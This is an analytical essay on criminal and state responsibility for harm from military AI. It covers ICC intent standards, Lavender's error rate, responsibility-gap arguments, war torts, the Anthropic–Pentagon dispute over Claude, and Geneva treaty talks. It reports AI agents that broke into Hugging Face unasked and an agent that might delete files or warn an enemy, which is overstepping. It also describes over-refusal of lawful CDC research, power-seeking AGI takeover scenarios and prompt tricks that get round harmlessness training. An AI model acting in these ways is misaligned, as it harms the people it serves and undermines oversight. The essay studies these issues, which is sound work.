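Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the Court can normally convict people only if they acted with "intent and knowledge" (International Criminal Court, 2021). Under the article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

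Two war crimes matter most for AI targeting:

- **Attacking civilians.** This means intentionally directing an attack against the civilian population, or against individual civilians who aren't taking part in the fighting.
- **Launching a disproportionate attack.** The attacker must know that the attack will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The Statute has this crime for wars between states but no equivalent for civil wars.

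Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The officer in the classifier strike would therefore be acquitted. He thought he was attacking a command post, so he neither meant to attack civilians nor knew he was doing so.

American lawyers commonly distinguish four levels of guilty mind, and whether a commander is convicted can depend on which one a court requires. The last column gives the approach of the international tribunal that tried crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

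| State of mind | The commander's attitude to civilian deaths | ICC | Yugoslav tribunal, for attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants them | Enough | Enough |
| Knowledge | Doesn't want them but is practically certain of them | Generally enough, though disputed for attacking civilians | Enough |
| Recklessness | Accepts a serious risk of them | Not enough, as judges now read Article 30 | Enough |
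| Negligence | Should have noticed the risk but didn't | Not enough, except for some commanders whose forces commit crimes | Not enough |

### Why recklessness is contested

After American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people administratively and prosecuted nobody. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) also describes the killing of civilians as unintentional, and classes it as reckless or negligent. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of criminal charges "inexplicable" and pointed to earlier war crimes cases based on recklessness.

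Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, start with the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long held that a person who accepts that a result is possible, without being certain of it, acts wilfully. The Yugoslav tribunal adopted this reading in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo.

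These precedents are less uniform than they look in a list. The Yugoslav tribunal rejected recklessness for one type of murder charge. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted awareness of a "substantial likelihood", but it was deciding whether Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, had aided other people's crimes, not whether he had attacked anyone himself. The law professor Brian Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, also argues that tribunals are only a subsidiary source of customary law, which limits how much their judgments can prove.

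The ICC's judges, by contrast, held to the strict reading of Article 30 in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and declined to base guilt on foreseeing and accepting a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). A commander who accepted a serious risk to civilians could therefore have been convicted by the Yugoslav tribunal but acquitted by the ICC.

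Punishing recklessness is difficult because every attack carries some risk of hitting the wrong person. If accepting any risk were a crime, every commander who ordered an attack would be guilty. A workable rule has to cover only unjustified risks, and judges would have to decide long after the battle, perhaps without the classified intelligence, which risks were justified.

### Bo on autonomous weapons

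Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, examines what these rules mean for autonomous weapons in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). She imagines a weapon that its makers programmed to attack tanks but that targets a bus full of civilians, while an operator who could have stopped it does nothing. She finds three obstacles to convicting the operator.

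The operator failed to act, but both treaties define unlawful attacks as things people do, such as "launching" or "directing" them. An attacker has a duty to check targets and suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but neither treaty makes breaching that duty a crime. Most national legal systems treat a failure to act like an act when someone had a duty to prevent the harm. The drafters of the Rome Statute considered a provision on omissions and deleted it, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion implies. Even a court that accepted guilt by omission would have to decide whether the operator had time to react.

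The operator did not choose the bus as a target either. An attack that hits soldiers and civilians without distinction is illegal, but neither treaty makes it a separate crime. Courts have instead prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo finds this awkward, because an indiscriminate attack involves failing to aim properly, while an attack on civilians involves aiming at them.

Finally, the operator may have noticed the risk and dismissed it. That is recklessness, with all the disagreement that surrounds it.

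Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, thinks that if the ICC accepted recklessness, it could convict a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack, but most operators would still escape liability. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and working with a machine changes what people notice. An operator who trusts the screen, as the Army had taught the Patriot crews to do, may never consciously accept the risk.

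### The commander who accepts a 10% error rate

Suppose a commander orders strikes on men whom a program has marked as militants. He has read a report that one in ten of them is not a militant, which is the error rate officers gave for Lavender. He wants to kill only militants and would remove the other names if he knew which they were. If the errors are independent, his chance of attacking at least one wrongly marked man rises quickly with the number of strikes.

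| Strikes on marked men | Chance that at least one was not a militant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

The commander can truthfully say of any single strike that he expected to hit a militant, but over 44 strikes he is practically certain to hit somebody who isn't one. The defence would want the ICC to judge each strike alone, and a prosecutor would want it to judge the campaign as a whole, because a wrongful death then "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

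Even if the prosecutor wins that argument, the defence can reply that the crime is directing an attack against civilians, and the commander directed each attack at a man he thought 90% likely to be a militant. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) cites a 2008 decision in the Katanga case as requiring direct intent for such crimes. On that reading, knowing that some of the dead will be civilians is different from aiming at civilians, and the Court would probably acquit.

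Under an earlier approach, he might have been convicted. According to the legal scholar Badar, ICC pre-trial judges once distinguished cases by how likely the harm was. They inferred intent when someone went ahead despite a known, substantial risk, but required clear or express acceptance of the result when the risk was low. A signed order approving a list with a 10% error rate would be good evidence of express acceptance. Later judges abandoned this approach, although the law professor Kai Ambos argued that some stricter versions of it could still fit within Article 30.

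Charging the commander with disproportionate attacks wouldn't make the error rate much more important. Suppose he expects each strike on a home to kill 15 bystanders. If the program never misidentified a target, he would expect 15 civilian deaths for each militant killed. With a 10% error rate, he expects 15.1 civilian deaths and 0.9 militant deaths per strike, or about 16.8 civilians for each militant. Of the 15.1 civilian deaths, 15 result from the decision to bomb homes. A court that accepted a ratio of 15 to 1 as proportionate would be unlikely to find 16.8 to 1 "clearly excessive".

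The Yugoslav tribunal's standard would fit him much better, since he accepted that he might kill civilians but wasn't certain that he would. The court would still have to decide whether the risk was justified, which would depend largely on what else he could have done. If another hour of checking would have removed half the wrong names and he had the staff to do it, he would have a poor defence. He would have a better one if the men were about to attack a village and he had no time. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. Bo notes that states haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons either.

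The officer who approved each name might be less guilty than the commander. If nobody had told the officer about the error rate, he didn't knowingly accept it. Blame for recklessness therefore tends to move up the chain of command to whoever read the report.

The case is easier to judge morally than legally. The commander didn't murder the misidentified men, but their deaths weren't an accident either, because he chose to expose other people to a serious danger for his own side's benefit and could have reduced it.

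### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

The commander knew the error rate, so there was somebody to blame. Philosophers have been more interested in cases where nobody could have known. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
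2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so its makers and operators can't predict everything it will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do will have no responsible author.

Robert Sparrow turned this into an argument against using highly autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

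1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't be, if they warned that it might attack the wrong target and couldn't control what it later chose.
3. The commander can't be, because his orders didn't determine whom it attacked.
4. The machine can't be, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate, so an army may not use such a weapon.

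Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that we owe it even to our enemies to treat their lives as important enough for someone to answer for their deaths.

Lawyers make a related argument on different grounds. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the gap as the absence of any human with the guilty mind that a crime requires. This legal gap is wider than the philosophers' gap, because the ICC might well acquit the commander who accepts a 10% error rate, even though he is morally responsible.

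### Whether the gap survives the replies

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that a commander can have control even if he can't predict the victim. The commander decides whether to send the weapon, and so controls whether it harms anyone. Similarly, a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite even though he couldn't predict whom it would bite. This is a good argument when the weapon is known to be dangerous. If years of honest testing had found nothing wrong with it, the commander would still have controlled its release, but it would be unfair to blame him for a fault that nobody could have found.

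In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths would be nobody's fault. They compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. Suppose regulators allow one wrongful killing per 1,000 uses, and an army uses the weapon 5,000 times. Five wrongful killings would be within the limit. Fifty would mean that somebody designed, built, approved or used the weapon badly. Ten would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a weapon that exactly met the limit would by chance cause ten or more about 3% of the time.

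The comparison is imperfect because people who drive over a bridge also benefit from it, and their own government sets the standard. Civilians in an enemy country have no say in how often an attacking army's weapons may kill them. Simpson and Müller partly meet this objection by allowing the weapon only if its use is fair to those exposed to the risk. An army would need to show that civilians were no worse off than if it fought by other means, and no army has published figures that show this.

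In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard objects to Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. He argues that if the machine really decides, it is an agent and can be responsible. If it doesn't, it only carries out what people decided when they designed, programmed and deployed it, and those people share the responsibility. Arthur Samuel said much the same about his checkers program. This is a good argument against saying that machines choose to kill, but it doesn't settle whether any of the people involved deserves blame. A hundred engineers could each make a reasonable choice and together still produce a weapon that attacks buses.

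The law's method for holding superiors responsible has a similar limit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to stop them, but only if someone under his command committed a crime. A weapon can't form a criminal intention, and Rethinking SLIC notes that the lack of a guilty "primary perpetrator" might prevent a conviction.

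The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) examines that responsibility in the case of military AI. A state can owe reparations for an unlawful attack by its forces even if it had no guilty mind. Sparrow does not include states in his list of candidates for responsibility. Adding them meets his demand that somebody be accountable, but it does not satisfy the wish to see an individual punished.

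After these replies, there are probably still some deaths for which no individual deserves blame, but they are not unique to AI. Bo reports the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's argument that a soldier isn't a criminal if he fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, or if he destroys a vehicle he honestly believes is a tank. Heller thinks the gap in blame is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one we already have. Sparrow's opening premise looks too strong, because it would also rule out cruise missiles.

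Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are too entangled to compare as Heller does. She also worries that people will be blamed unfairly. As automation took over more of flying, people went on blaming pilots for crashes. A court under pressure to find someone guilty might likewise blame a junior operator who had only 20 seconds to decide based on what a screen showed.

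### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are closer to Matthias's machine than Lavender is. Lavender marked people because officers had asked it for a list, whereas nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Nobody reads most of an agent's steps, so its users may not know what it is doing until the harm is done. Robillard can still trace the agents' behaviour to the people who trained and deployed them, but those people had not chosen Hugging Face as a target.

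Jain points out that it is hard in practice to identify who carried out a cyberattack, let alone establish whether that person had a guilty mind. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers during a war, investigators might not be able to tell which state it belonged to or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

Yet the incidents also weaken the argument, because developers and armed forces can no longer say that nobody could have expected such a break-in. Like the commander with the 10% error rate, they can't predict the next victim, but anyone who deploys such an agent without better barriers is still reckless.

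A moral gap is most likely the first time a machine causes harm in a new way, and it narrows once people know about the risk. Agents may keep reopening it by finding new ways to cause harm. The legal gap is slower to close, since knowing about a risk is not enough for a conviction at the ICC.

### Paying without proof of intent

Rebecca Crootof thinks the remedy for harm by autonomous weapons should come from tort law rather than criminal law. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, observes that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and then nobody would be criminally liable. A *tort* is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Crootof proposes that states should pay for what their weapons do, just as a factory owner may have to pay an injured worker. She first proposed this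 for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons and later extended it to civilian harm in war more generally, including from lawful attacks.

Crootof thinks people who didn't act wilfully should escape criminal punishment, so she doesn't want to lower the standard for war crimes. But this leaves the victims of accidents with nothing, and even a conviction doesn't guarantee that victims get any money. Compensation would give them official recognition and some redress, and would give armies a financial reason to be careful. That incentive is weak at present because American military contractors don't pay for defects in their products. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences.

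The strength of the incentive would depend on the size of the payment. If an extra check cost $20,000 per target and cut the share of misidentified people from 10% to 5%, it would cost $2 million over 100 strikes and save five people. An army that cared only about money would pay for the check if each wrongful death cost it more than $400,000. The United States has made voluntary condolence payments in Afghanistan, typically of a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 a death, the army would spend $2 million to save $25,000 in compensation, so a rich state could treat payments of that size as a fee for killing people carelessly.

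Victims wouldn't need to prove intent, but they would still need to prove which state fired the weapon and, unless fighters' families could claim too, that the dead were civilians. After the Minab school strike, researchers identified most of the victims by name, yet the American president still denied that his forces were responsible. Hathaway and Khan describe a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, after which the unit that had ordered it also assessed the casualties. The military eventually counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead, and didn't classify another 60 people as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. A state that had to pay for each civilian killed would have even more reason to avoid classifying the dead as civilians, so someone independent would have to do the counting.

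Paying the same compensation for a murder and for an accident need not imply that the two are morally alike, because compensation is based on what the victims lost, which is the same in both cases. A court can still imprison the murderer. The more serious difficulty is that states would have to agree to the system. Those that carry out the most air strikes would expect to pay the most, and they can refuse to join. Families usually can't sue a foreign state in their own courts over its military operations, because international law generally gives states immunity.

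Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties and found recurring failures. In the article's part on reform, which she wrote alone, Hathaway stresses states' legal duty to correct systems that keep producing the same mistakes, and argues that convicting more individuals would not reduce errors that come from a faulty system. Crootof's scheme could support this duty because every claim would leave a record, and an army that had paid for the same error 50 times could hardly deny knowing about it.

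## Why a remedy for one kind of harm can worsen the other

An army that corrected its recurring targeting mistakes, as Hathaway wants, would kill fewer people by accident. It would also have better weapons, which a commander could use to kill civilians deliberately. Safeguards against that commander carry a risk too, because software that can refuse a murderous order may also refuse a lawful one on which soldiers' lives depend.

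### When better engineering helps a murderer

Suppose an army issues 1,000 strike orders, and its system has a 90% chance of carrying out each one correctly. When a lawful order goes wrong, the strike hits civilians, but when an order to attack civilians goes wrong, the missile lands in an empty field. If engineers raise the system's reliability to 99%, fewer lawful strikes will hit civilians by mistake, but more of the attacks ordered against civilians will succeed.

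| Orders aimed at civilians | Strikes that hit civilians at 90% reliability | At 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 95 by mistake + 45 on purpose = 140 | 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50 + 450 = 500 | 5 + 495 = 500 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 20 + 720 = 740 | 2 + 792 = 794 |

The improvement protects civilians if fewer than half of the orders are murderous and harms them if more than half are. If a deliberate attack kills ten times as many civilians as a mistaken one, the break-even point falls to one murderous order in 11.

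The example exaggerates the conflict in one respect, because a missile that misses one group of civilians may hit another. Precision adds little for killers who don't care which civilians die, such as the drone pilots in Kherson who attacked whoever was outdoors. Reliability matters more to a government hunting members of one minority, or to coup plotters who need software to carry out many steps as instructed.

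### The argument about aligned AI

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a more general argument. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. A system is *aligned*, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument has four steps:

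1. A misaligned AGI would pursue goals its designers didn't intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to acquire them.
2. If it were far more capable than people, it could succeed, and humanity might lose control of its future.
3. An aligned AGI would have the same abilities but would use them for whoever controlled it. If those people wanted to subjugate everyone else, it would help them.
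4. People can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't follow their instructions, so this kind of misuse depends on fairly good alignment.

Other things being equal, then, better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely.

The most disputed claim is that a misaligned AGI would seek power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may not serve a goal any better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system so much more capable than people. They add that extra power keeps helping with a goal that has no limits, such as maximising pleasure, though not with a limited one, such as having fun tonight.

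Other critics expect AGI to have habits suited to particular situations but no overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that it would probably still learn to plan, because planning is so useful, and that its habits can include grabbing power if training rewards it. They claim only that the danger is credible and accept that establishing it would take extensive evidence.

The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a single catastrophic attack may need much less control than a long plan, as its proponents partly concede. Officers still found Lavender, an AI targeting system, useful even though it reportedly chose the wrong man one time in ten.

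### Training methods that can serve either purpose

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the methods developers use now, and argue that several of them probably make misuse easier:

- **Learning from feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another model does the comparing. Developers use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but a helpful and honest model is also more useful to a poisoner. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users get round it with cleverly worded prompts, and a little further training can remove it.
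- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert it to strengthen that trait. Someone else can use the same technique to make a model more dishonest or more inclined to seek power.
- **Corrigibility.** This is the property of letting people correct a system's goals. If its owners can correct it, a thief or a new government can redirect it.

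The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

The danger each method adds depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can type a prompt can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. The designers have all of this access, and so does anyone who steals the model or downloads a published one. In war, the most important case may be a government that orders the designers to cooperate, because safeguards against ordinary users would not stop it.

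Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They cover only a few methods and do not measure how much any of them increases misuse.

### Why the conflict is not inevitable

A system aligned with one group can wrong everybody outside that group. If developers could instead align it with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would leave nobody out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this possibility to show that alignment doesn't entail misuse by definition. They doubt that such alignment would protect people in practice, because anyone with enough access could retrain the system. It would also be hard to apply to weapons, because a weapon can't serve the interests of the soldiers it kills.

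They find more promise in research on *robustness*, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. This could block trick prompts without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. They also suggest AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if its goals are wrong. A drawback of robustness is that a system nobody can redirect will be hard to correct if its makers chose its goals badly.

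Social measures are less likely to reduce one danger while worsening the other. Slowing a race between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release and making companies liable for harm could all reduce both. Publishing a powerful model is an exception, because it helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating among a few people, but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

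Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider an AGI that actively resists misuse. A very capable system might do this well, but training might make it obedient enough to be useful without making it resist every bad order. Many customers would also not want an assistant that refuses their requests.

### What a refusal can catch

Suppose a military language model is trained to refuse unlawful orders, and it refuses 95% of them but also mistakenly refuses 2% of lawful ones. If ten of 1,000 orders are unlawful, it blocks nine or ten of them along with about 20 lawful orders, so about two in three of its refusals are mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 are unlawful, it blocks 475 of them and only ten lawful ones. Its refusals are therefore most often correct in an army whose leaders give many unlawful orders, but those leaders also have the strongest reason to remove the safeguard.

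Refusal also depends on the information the system has. The computers on the *Vincennes* had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, so software that could object might have saved 290 people. At Minab, the target database described the school as a naval facility, so software trained never to attack schools would not have objected unless it also checked the entry. The Patriot's computer had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile. Refusal is therefore better at stopping openly murderous orders than at catching errors in the machine's own data.

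Building machines that can refuse orders could restore a check that AI might remove, since a leader with an obedient machine army wouldn't risk the kind of refusal that stopped the Soviet coup of 1991. But if an air defence system mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and declines to fire, its crew may be dead before anyone can overrule it.

Declining is also less dangerous than intervening. An AI agent that mistook a lawful operation for a massacre might delete the target files or warn the enemy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face similarly took steps nobody had requested. The resulting deaths would be harm that originated in a machine, even though the developers had trained the agent to prevent misuse.

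### Anthropic's two conditions

In the autumn of 2025, during discussions about a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out much of the correspondence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The correspondence shows that Anthropic defended each restriction as a protection against both deliberate human misuse and harm that originates in the machine.

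| Condition | Concern about misuse | Concern about unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended |
| No lethal autonomous warfare | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that such uses need firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" | Claude couldn't yet do this reliably, and a mistake could be grave |

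The surveillance condition was mainly about misuse. A more accurate Claude would collect less by accident, but it would also be a better tool for a government that wanted to watch its citizens. Amodei presented the weapons condition to the Pentagon as mainly about unreliability. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". That objection should no longer apply if testing shows that the model is reliable enough, but his January essay gives a reason to keep the limit even then.

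Neither condition was a general objection to killing. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The conditions wouldn't have stopped officers from using Claude inside Maven to help choose targets in Iran, as long as people decided on the strikes.

Crootof reads the weapons condition as a contractor's warning that its product was unfit for the job. She finds the warning credible because contractors usually have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. But she also thinks private companies are a poor check on the military. A company's refusal may change only who sells the software. At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

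### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

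Part of the Pentagon's case was about who should decide. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, the lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the military's business but can't become embedded in its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is persuasive where the law is adequate, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It is less persuasive about surveillance, where Anthropic complained that the law had fallen behind.

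The Pentagon also argued that the restrictions, which were meant to prevent misuse, made Claude unreliable. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He later said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. If this is accurate, the arrangement would have worked poorly for an officer with a missile approaching.

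There was little evidence that Claude would fail in this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits in Anthropic's military terms were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model it had already delivered. The refusals that government lawyers cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Researchers who study dangerous diseases presumably ask questions like those a poisoner would ask. Anthropic later fixed the problem, but the refusals are an example of a safeguard against misuse obstructing lawful work.

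### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked one of the two supply-chain designations. The law behind that designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. His department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

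On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law also required malice, and that the Pentagon had warned of deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

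The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. Lin had found that each new model must completely replace the old one, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. These tests should reveal frequent refusals but could miss rare ones. The majority's worry was therefore reasonable in principle, but it applies to any model whose developer trains it to decline some requests.

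Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They warned that developers can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic had already requested a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the decision changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products.

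### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to an AP story carried by WFTV. A group of government experts will do the work and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, A News reports.

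Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating a set of rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters, and in October 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

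One reason given for binding rules on autonomous weapons is that their effects are hard to predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that a soldier who fires a bullet knows roughly where it will go, while a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, which makes it hard to spare civilians as the law requires. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex judgements involved, and fears that criminals and armed groups will get weapons that target people unless states ban them. Supporters of binding rules also want them in place before such weapons become too common to regulate easily.

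States that call existing law sufficient reply that it already covers every weapon. An army may not attack civilians with a rifle or a robot, and it may not use a weapon that can't distinguish them from soldiers against a crowd containing both. A new ban might also rule out machines that would make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, and it wouldn't bind governments that refused to join. Activists at the talks accused Russia above all of obstruction, and AP says that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons, but their interest in the outcome doesn't refute the argument.

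The argument against a new treaty is stronger for deliberate misuse than for machine-originated harm. The attacks in Kherson were already crimes under existing law, so no new treaty was needed to prohibit them. For harm that originates in machines, however, existing rules don't specify how predictable a weapon must be, and criminal courts generally can't convict without proof of a guilty mind.

### Which harm each rule would address

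The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) also urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

| Proposed rule | Harm it mainly addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Machine-originated harm, and reckless use of weapons with known faults | A dependable weapon in the hands of someone who wants to kill civilians |
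| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Misuse, such as hunting an ethnic group, and errors about who is a fighter | Piloted drones, and weapons aimed at vehicles that hit a bus |
| Required human control | Machine-originated harm, if the person has the time and information to notice an error | A person who wants the harm, or who approves targets after a glance |

By itself, a ban on unpredictable weapons could cause the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. Manufacturers would respond by making weapons that follow instructions more exactly, including criminal ones. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would partly offset this by keeping the most dangerous of these weapons out of arsenals and off the market. But armies would lose a weapon they could lawfully have used against enemy soldiers.

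If these rules applied only to autonomous weapons, they would not clearly cover decision-support systems such as Lavender or Maven. A requirement for human control could cover such systems only if it also applied to how targets are chosen and how much time officers have to check them.

Human control can also conflict with machine refusal, because a person who can overrule the software can overrule its refusal to take part in a massacre. States could avoid part of this conflict by requiring both a person and the software to approve an attack, so that either could stop it. This rule would suit a planned strike on a building, where a mistaken refusal usually just delays the strike. It would be much harder to accept on a ship under missile attack, where the crew would need to override a mistaken refusal within seconds.

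## Weighing the two dangers

When a rule against one kind of harm can worsen the other, governments need to know which kind is larger. They can look at how many people each has killed, at databases of AI incidents, or at what experts expect.

### Counting the dead

In the best-documented military cases, machines that did something nobody intended have killed few people. The total depends on which cases count.

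| Cases included | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Patriot shootings of 2003 and the gun at Lohatla | 12 |
| Also the wedding at Kuhestak, if a guidance fault caused the miss | 17 |
| Also Iran Air Flight 655, if the *Vincennes*'s equipment counts as the cause | 307 |

All 12 people in the top row served in the military that fired the weapon or in an allied one, and militaries investigate such deaths closely. If a machine error kills a family on the enemy's side, the military may record the strike as a success or never examine the site. The true number is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

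The number of people killed in strikes where AI helped to choose the target is also unknown, but it is almost certainly much larger. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel hasn't said which of its strikes relied on the Gospel or Lavender. If strikes that used those systems caused half of the deaths, the figure is about 35,000, and if they caused only one in 100, it is about 700, which is still more than twice the largest total in the table.

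An army might have killed many of these people without AI. Israel attacked about three times as many targets a day in the first weeks of the 2023 war as in 2021. If software explained the whole increase, about two-thirds of the strikes would not have happened without it. The true share must be lower because commanders had also widened the category of people they would bomb. Some of the dead were fighters the army could lawfully kill, so counting all deaths from deliberate use of AI overstates misuse.

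The men whom Lavender misidentified are the hardest to assign to either danger, because a machine made the errors but officers reportedly accepted them. By the officers' figures, the program had wrongly marked about 3,700 people when its list was longest. If the army killed a tenth of them, those 370 deaths would be more than in all the cases in the table combined. Most deaths from machine error in war may well have happened inside campaigns of deliberate killing, where software checks far more people than an air defence battery does.

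### Nine thousand incidents

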